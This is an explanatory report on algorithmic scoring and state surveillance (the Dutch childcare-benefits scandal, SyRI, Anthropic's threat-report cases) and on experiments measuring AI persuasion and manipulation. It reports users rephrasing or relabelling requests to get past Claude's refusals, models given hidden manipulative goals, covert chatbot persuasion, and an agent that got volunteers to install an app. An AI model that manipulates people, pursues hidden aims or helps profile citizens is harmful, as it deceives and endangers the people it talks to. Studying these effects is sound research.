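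Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000. Families lost savings, homes and jobs. More than 2,000 of their children went into care. It is hard to say how many of these placements the scandal caused, because Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that comparable families had experienced child protection measures about as often. The government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful demands for repayment.

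The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and recognised victims receive at least €30,000. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but these claims are slow to settle. The foundation that handles most of them settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, 2026, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*). If the target rate reflects the true backlog, some 10,000 claims remain, and settling them at the present pace would take until about the middle of 2029. The group of victims is also still growing. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a judgment holding the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to questions to the government from three members of parliament (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een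 uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters with about 270,000 people on it. Many did not know they were listed, so they could not object. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for the list in 2022.

A court stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate Dutch programme, before anyone had shown comparable damage. A 2014 law let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data about residents, including work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing, education and health insurance. A risk model then flagged people for possible fraud investigation. The authorities used SyRI in a handful of municipalities, mainly in poor districts, and did not notify the people it flagged.

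In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, so neither residents nor the court could check how it worked or whether it discriminated against poorer areas. The civil society groups that brought the case did not have to prove that the system had misjudged a particular person, because it was enough that people had no way to find out whether it had misjudged them. The government did not appeal.

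### Welfare, housing and policing in other cases

Amsterdam later tried to build the kind of system that critics of SyRI had asked for, as *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. The city's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications for the risk of errors. Its developers left out nationality and gender, tested for bias and consulted an advisory council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced this bias in tests. Amsterdam abandoned the model after a trial on real applications, in which it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women and was no better than caseworkers at finding errors.

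The city discovered the failure only because it ran a limited trial and compared the results with its own staff's work. An operator who had stopped after the successful tests would have believed that the bias was gone. Still, one pilot cannot establish that fair scoring is impossible.

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 and received a score of 324 from SafeRent, a US tenant-screening service. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that the landlord's threshold was 443. Louis offered references showing 16 years of rent paid on time, but the management company told her that it accepted no appeals. She had a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent. Her lawsuit argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it ignored such vouchers and relied on debts unrelated to rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault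 and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts validated the score. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the score discriminated, but the refusal to consider her references is not in dispute.

In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained documents about a British Ministry of Justice project that used data on at least 100,000 people to predict who was likely to kill. The ministry said the project was only for research. Someone flagged by such a model can't disprove the prediction, because the crime has not happened.

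### State surveillance with language models

The systems described so far used fixed rules or statistical models built for one purpose. Anthropic's threat report describes how security services and their contractors use a general language model. In some cases the model rated people, in others it rated texts, and in one it only wrote the software.

| Case | What the model rated | What the model did | What people did |
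|---|---|---|---|
| Police academy student, China | Persons | Wrote guidance placing ten named citizens in categories of "control" | Rephrased a request that the model had refused |
| Briefings for Chinese officials | Mainly content | Scored news and posts by political sensitivity, reworded them and suggested enforcement | Set the scoring and wording rules |
| S2T platform, Gulf region | Persons, from their posts | Sorted users by group, location and leaning, with confidence ratings | Chose the categories and supplied the posts |
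| Two Iranian units | Persons, from their networks | Helped analyse 155,216 tweets and built software for case files | Chose whom to monitor and kept the files |
| Lakana 360, Mali | Nobody | Wrote the platform's software | Removed the warrant check and deployed the platform with other models |

Anthropic's account does not make it entirely clear who chose the ten citizens. In one passage, Anthropic says the police academy student identified them, and in another it says the model produced the guidance that named them. The model may have taken the names from material the student supplied. Either way, the model did the sorting, and a single prompt produced a document that could pass for a junior officer's work.

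The briefings came from a different operation, probably a contractor with government clients. Its pipeline handled between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day. The model scored each article for political sensitivity and applied house rules, such as putting scare quotes around "human rights violations". Newsrooms and content moderators also rate content, but this operation catalogued dissidents and activists as well. Since an article usually has an author and often names other people, anyone who sorted the scored articles by name could rate those people without asking the model to do so.

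The S2T platform profiled individual social media users. Anthropic banned the account behind it in June 2026 and links it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of surveillance products. The operator gave the model about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, chosen from urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. Each answer came with a confidence rating, which can make a guess look measured, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that anyone checked the guesses against the truth. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

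In Iran, 16 accounts belonged to two units that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analysed the 155,216 tweets to map networks and listed 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also used the model to build a web interface for "Arman", a shared case-management system. Each file in Arman holds a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". The unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but Anthropic does not say that the model profiled them. The model refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of the tools, including a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested users' identities.

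The tab turns a profile into a social score in practice, because an official reads a person's beliefs in the same file as their criminal record before deciding what to do. Anthropic also found evidence that the units vetted candidates for official positions, so officials could use a file to deny someone a job as well as their freedom.

Lakana 360, the Malian platform covering 25 million SIM cards, can recognise a speaker's voice across different cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings from phone data. The encryption flag is particularly crude because it catches journalists and bank customers as well as anyone plotting violence. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of these cases to the platform.

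Another Chinese operation, directed at religious groups, used no numerical scores. One operator used the model to fill in templates about Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Presbyterians. Each template had a heading for leverage that officials could use against the person. A reader can tell from files like these who would be easiest to pressure, even though the files do not rank anyone.

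### Scoring at work

Employers can use scores on people who have little choice about taking part. In November 2025, Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that rates the sentiment of a call. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software rates all of them. Employers present this as more consistent and objective.

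Sentiment scores are also harder to challenge. Some workers saw their scores drop after the software arrived and got no explanation, and managers often understood the system too poorly to give one. Union representatives told the researchers that the scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%, or £200 for a worker with £500 of variable pay a month. That figure comes from interviews in eight call centres and describes the upper end, so it may not be typical.

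Suppliers and managers say that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives suspect that it also picks up tone and accent, which would disadvantage some workers, including neurodivergent ones. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so this is unconfirmed. Törnberg's finding that 19 language models associated a dialect with anger makes the suspicion reasonable, although those models read text and the call-centre software may work quite differently.

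The opportunity to appeal made workers feel less negative about the software. In some call centres, they can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but elsewhere such a review is hard to get. The representatives also complained that employers often consulted them only after deciding to buy the system, when the link between scores and pay was no longer open to discussion.

Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic that the Russian mercenary group Wagner founded and funded, used scores to measure its journalists' loyalty. A Russian-speaking manager had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also wrote job descriptions, a scoring rubric and a three-strike dismissal procedure. The manager's team scored the journalists' articles against the rubric and asked Claude whom to keep and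 whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the manager gave the weighting a neutral name and kept using it.

An editor may judge journalists' articles, but this rating became a social score when it counted political loyalty and the total decided who kept a job. The new name for the criterion would also have hidden the role of loyalty from a journalist who asked to see the rubric. Anthropic does not report whether the station dismissed anyone because of their score.

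### What people stop saying

Self-censorship is harder to document than a lost flat or a wrongful debt, because the evidence is what people did not say. The best studies concern surveillance in general rather than scoring. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics. Visits fell by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and most of the readers presumably had nothing to hide. The timing fits the explanation that people were afraid of looking suspicious, although a comparison over time cannot rule out every other cause.

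An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, *Under Surveillance* (2016), comes closer to showing cause. She showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made some participants, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular. The study measured only what people said they would do.

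In March 2025 *Axios* reported that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. That September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had unlawfully chilled the speech of foreign academics by detaining and trying to deport pro-Palestinian activists. Professors had testified that they stopped attending protests or publishing on the subject. Testimony also showed that analysts had compiled reports on protesters from a list of about 5,000 names, most of them from a private website. The professors' fear came from the arrests, and people working from a list, rather than AI, had done much of the selection.

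No comparable study has isolated the effect of a score in a city such as Meritown. Its rules give residents a reason to keep quiet, since they can lose their grade for a lawful petition. A drop in petitions could mean that residents are content, afraid, or now complaining in ways the committee does not see, and local officials have little reason to find out which.

### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

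Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that governments are targeting the same people as before, and Anthropic's cases mostly support this. In nearly all cases, state-aligned operators targeted communities that their governments had persecuted for years, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and opponents of the Iranian regime.

The old targets are still the main ones, but lower costs can let an agency get further down its list, and it now takes far less to become a target. The Chinese religious affairs operation covered cardinals and also a college instructor and other private citizens, whom a human analyst might never have had time for. The platform in Mali collects data on everybody, so targets can be chosen later. These cases involve governments, as did Klein's remark, but in a separate case in Anthropic's report, a single person combined stolen records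 into a dark web service where anyone could look up members of a political movement by name.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to Anthropic's customers. Users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Chinese government entities had previously asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people categorised as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

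Each company sees only its own accounts, and Anthropic says it picked its cases for being notable and new, so the cases can't show how common such scoring is or whether it is growing. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, where neither company can see how they are used. A developer also usually can't trace a document after it leaves the chat. The number of victims in the Dutch scandal is known because parents could sue, journalists could publish and parliament could demand the files. The list the student made is the only record of what happened to the ten citizens on it, and nobody outside the Chinese police knows whether officers ever went to their homes.

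## How well AI conversation changes beliefs and actions

Marta's case is invented, so it isn't evidence that a false neighbour's message would change what someone does. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on roughly 100,000 people. In paid experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes shifts opinions and gets a noticeable share of people to sign petitions or give money. The effect is far smaller when a chatbot slips its message into conversations about other things, and most of the change in opinion fades within months.

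### How such an experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, to give a baseline attitude. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a group. One group talks to a model instructed to persuade them. The control group talks to a model about something unrelated, or reads a text. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again or gets the chance to do something, such as sign a petition.

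The control group matters because some people change their answers or sign petitions without any persuasion. If 30% of the control group and 42% of the group exposed to persuasion sign, the effect is 12 percentage points (pp). Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval to show how far chance could have moved the estimate in either direction.

Some researchers also report the average movement on the 0–100 scale in percentage points, which is easy to mistake for the percentage of people who changed sides. An average of 5 points can mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

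Most of these experiments measure persuasion of any kind. A participant whose view shifts by 10 points gets the same score whether the cause was good evidence or a well-targeted scare tactic. To study manipulation, researchers also have to control or classify what the model does.

### When the model has orders to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while the control group read information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

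In both conversation groups, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two funds. Under explicit steering, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. Under non-explicit steering, it had only the goal and an order not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale on their own side, and as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint. They then offered participants a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and one that meant giving up or risking part of a bonus. Participants learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

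The results are odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 153 of 435 people in the control group flipped (35%, or odds of 0.54 to 1), compared with 327 of 502 under explicit steering (65%, or odds of 1.87 to 1). Dividing the second odds by the first gives a ratio of 3.44, which is large but does not mean that 3.44 times as many people flipped.

| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
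|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Free action | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
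| Free action | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Action with money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Action with money | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because of the model's built-in caution about medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users.

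Explicit steering, in which the model was told to manipulate, was more effective than non-explicit steering on only some outcomes. In the policy conversations, a second model checked the responses for eight kinds of manipulative cue and found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Explicit steering did better on one outcome in finance and on both belief outcomes in health, where 55% of participants who started on the opposite side from the model switched to its side, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering.

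Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may use guilt when somebody is already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped a little. The counts are also rough, because the judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

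Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India were more willing to act, although fewer strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool all the groups, including the one that never talked to the model, so they can't show whether the model worked differently in India.

AI models can also pursue hidden goals while giving ordinary advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim of making the person more dependent on it or promoting paid products. In others, it had a benevolent hidden aim or none. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation to the conversations, but the results did not correlate with how much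 people's beliefs changed. Models' direct predictions of belief change did correlate with the actual change, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

An auditor who searches an agent's messages for threats and guilt trips could therefore miss the conversations that change people most. The auditor would still catch attempts to manipulate people in these ways, which are a process harm.

### Petitions and donations

An operator may care more about what people do than about what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The first used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The actions included signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear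 weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates.

After a conversation averaging seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points (pp) more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 pp more likely in the second (p < 0.001 for both). They also gave more money, though the sums were tiny. In the first experiment, the share of a small bonus that people donated to the organisation behind the petition rose by 4.9 pp, or about 8 pence. In the second, people were 6.1 pp more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to that organisation. The effect was weaker when people could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. They clicked 2.3 more times, and this increase was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

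The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few data points there could still be a real link. By a standard approximation, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with an even wider range.

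The comparison of strategies is better evidence that changes in opinion and changes in action don't always go together. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people said they had learned closely predicted the change in their opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but did not predict signing.

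This is probably because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. The conversation got these supporters to act, which canvassers call mobilisation.

An agent could collect signatures for the council's incinerator from residents who already like the project, without changing anyone's mind. But Marta deleted complaints that she still believed in, and an experiment in which supporters sign a petition provides little evidence about whether an agent can make people act against their own opinions.

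The petition experiments also mix honest argument with other kinds of influence. The models hid their purpose, and some strategies relied on moral outrage or on regret the person might feel later. The results therefore can't show how much of the effect would have remained if the models had disclosed their purpose.

### Against professional persuaders

A large effect from AI matters less if any competent person could produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were two versions of Claude Opus, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. In three of the four studies, they discussed one of ten British policy questions, and the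 effects are points on a 0–100 agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 (3.3–6.1) | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8–8.7) | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4–8.5) | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8–9.7) | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
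| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7–11.8) | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |

The researchers gave the humans substantial help. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The 19 canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of the crowd workers, tournament winners or debaters had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

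In a fourth study, which measured donations of real money, Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 pp (1.5–11.6) and the AI increased it by 21.3 pp (16.6–26.0), which was 14.7 pp (11.3–18.1) more than the canvassers.

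The contest was in writing, which suits a language model. Canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner and appearance help, and the rules also stopped them from pasting in prepared text. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of these strangers. But an agent would also approach Marta in writing, so the result applies to her case.

### Information, prompting and training

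The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The content of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive a group was, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People had almost no sense of which partners were misleading them, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their impression that the partner had lied.

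The models were instructed to supply information and made no threats, but whether this was honest argument depends on why making more claims works. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Both would be ordinary persuasion, as long as the claims are true. But people may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, regardless of what it contains. Nobody can check much when a conversation of about 15 minutes includes 37 claims. An operator who relies on people judging a case by the length of the list is exploiting a mental shortcut, which is manipulation under the definition used here. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

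Prompting and further training can make a model present more claims and persuade more effectively. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%, so an effect of 10 points could grow to about 15 or 13. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Model size mattered less. Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

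That weakens any protection that depends on a few large companies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a similar result with a small open-weight model, using written texts instead of conversations. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training on persuasive writing increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version of the same model, while a further stage of training added almost nothing. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, even though the researchers had tailored them to each reader. This may be partly because GPT-4 is an old model and readers can't exchange messages with a text.

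### Whether personal data helps

If tailoring works, any profile an agent compiles can also be used to persuade that person. The best-known evidence that it works comes from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people took part in debates involving GPT-4 and human opponents. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such data. Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%, the "success rate" that reports of the study often give.

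Large studies have found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models and concluded that personalisation matters less than training and prompting. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes it as ineffective in that study. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews other work in which tailored messages did only modestly better than a well-written general one. In the paper's own tests, people chose AI adverts tailored to their personality about as often as human ones (51.1% against 48.9%). They chose AI adverts built on general principles, such as authority and consensus, over human ones 59.1% of the time.

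Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. The 81.2% figure compares a machine with data to a human without it, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of using a machine. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports a gap between the two, with GPT-4 only matching human debaters until it received minimal personal information. In the large studies, models with strong general prompts already supply dozens of facts, which may leave little for tailoring to add. Even without a profile, a model in conversation also learns what worries a person from their replies.

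"Tailoring" also covers several techniques. *Personalized to Persuade* distinguishes between signalling that a message is meant for the recipient, telling people things about themselves, and matching the content to what determines their behaviour. A greeting that mentions someone's town and an argument aimed at their objection are both personalised, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect. The evidence is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly used personalisation.

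The personal data also has to be accurate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Correct personalisation raised donations in only one of them, while messages with the wrong personalisation did worse than general ones in both. Experimenters usually get personal data from a questionnaire, but an agent often has to guess it, and models' guesses about personality correlate only weakly with people's own answers. If an agent took Pavel's joke literally and wrote to him as an opponent of the incinerator, the message would probably work less well than a general one.

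Chatbots can also use personal data from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and argue with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received the wearer's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (0.66–2.17). Across all conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (0.06–1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without.

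Only 24 people took part, and the lower end of the second interval is close to zero. A bigger problem is that the model was instructed to adapt its tone only when it also received the signals. In those conversations it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, and that style alone might have been more persuasive. A fairer comparison would give the model the same instructions in the control group, but with another person's heartbeat data.

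This evidence does not settle whether a profile helps an agent to manipulate someone. The large studies tested arguments about public policy, where the reader's age or party may hardly matter. The false neighbour used Marta's profile to find out that she was afraid of losing her flat, and for that purpose one correct fact may be more useful than a complete personality test.

### Whether anyone listens

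One objection to nearly all these results is that the researchers paid participants for their attention. Someone who would scroll past a political message on a phone will discuss it for ten minutes if paid £12 an hour. The papers on the petition and canvasser experiments also raise this objection.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested stealth persuasion by building a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified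 chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000–0.069) | 0.36 (0.31–0.41) |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, in pp | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9–24.9) |

Some of the gap arose because the subject rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. But even among people who did receive a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open chat. Brief remarks persuade less, and the hidden messages contained a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with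 212 in the open chat.

Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. A company that tried harder to influence its users would probably persuade more of them but also lose more customers.

The researchers tested a mild form of covert influence, using a topic they chose because opinions about it should be easy to change. They also paid people to hold ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter even less persuasion. However, the chatbot had no special training for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A companion app with a lonely user also has far more opportunities to persuade than a chatbot used for recipes.

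The council's agent differs from this chatbot because it chooses the subject and writes first. It doesn't have to wait for Marta to mention waste policy. But she can ignore it, and then nothing happens. The number of people whom such a campaign changes is

people reached × share who converse × effect of the conversation

Assuming that 2% of the people the agent reaches converse with it, and that the conversation raises the share of them who hold the promoted view by 5 percentage points, an agent that reaches 1,000,000 people changes 1,000 minds (1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05). This net figure excludes people who would have changed their minds anyway and subtracts any who move the other way.

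Doubling the share of people who reply has the same total result as doubling the effect of each conversation. AI moved opinions a little less than twice as far as professional canvassers did, so replacing the canvassers with an agent would not quite double the result. The agent has a much larger advantage in the number of conversations it can hold. Twenty thousand ten-minute conversations would take human canvassers more than 3,300 hours.

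A weak effect on many people can change more votes than a strong effect on a few. If a company applied the hidden persuasion of the eight-week experiment to a million regular users, an effect of 1 percentage point would change 10,000 votes, ten times as many as in the example. But the true effect could be zero, because the interval includes it. The company would also need users who talk to its chatbot as much as paid participants do.

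The formula needs an effect measured as a share of people, and an average shift of 5 points on a scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. The people who answer are also not a random sample. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. But engaged supporters are the people to reach if the operator is after signatures rather than changing minds.

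### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their contest again. In the three opinion studies, 2,782 people responded five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4–3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

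More of the effect seems to last over shorter intervals. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had their chatbot present social media favourably to people who were paid to discuss the subject. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations in the week of the conversation and 0.101 three weeks later, so more than half of it remained. If opinions in the reach example faded as they did in the contest, only about 150 of the 1,000 changed minds would remain changed after five to ten months.

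Persuasion that fades can still serve a campaign that needs a result on a certain date. An operator who talks to voters in the last week before a referendum needs them to agree only until they vote. Actions also last longer than the opinions behind them. A signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest, and the complaints that Marta deleted stay deleted when she stops worrying about her lease.

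An agent can also contact someone again before the effect of an earlier conversation has worn off. Velez and colleagues found no sign that hidden persuasion grew stronger over eight weeks, but their treated users had only two or three conversations on the subject in that period. Researchers have not yet tested an agent that writes every few days, remembers each reply and keeps the arguments that worked.

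## How agents find and exploit individual weaknesses over time

An agent that writes to the same person every few days has several advantages over one that has a single ten-minute conversation with them. It remembers what the person has said, so they would have to mention a detail such as their lease only once. The person may start to trust the agent and later depend on it, which makes its requests harder to refuse. The agent also learns from each reply, silence or deleted post which messages work on them.

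Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Twenty-two volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people. One was an agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that carried a summary of each day's chat into the next day and wrote first after long silences. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in romance scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (46%) did so for the agent and roughly four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also trusted the agent more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

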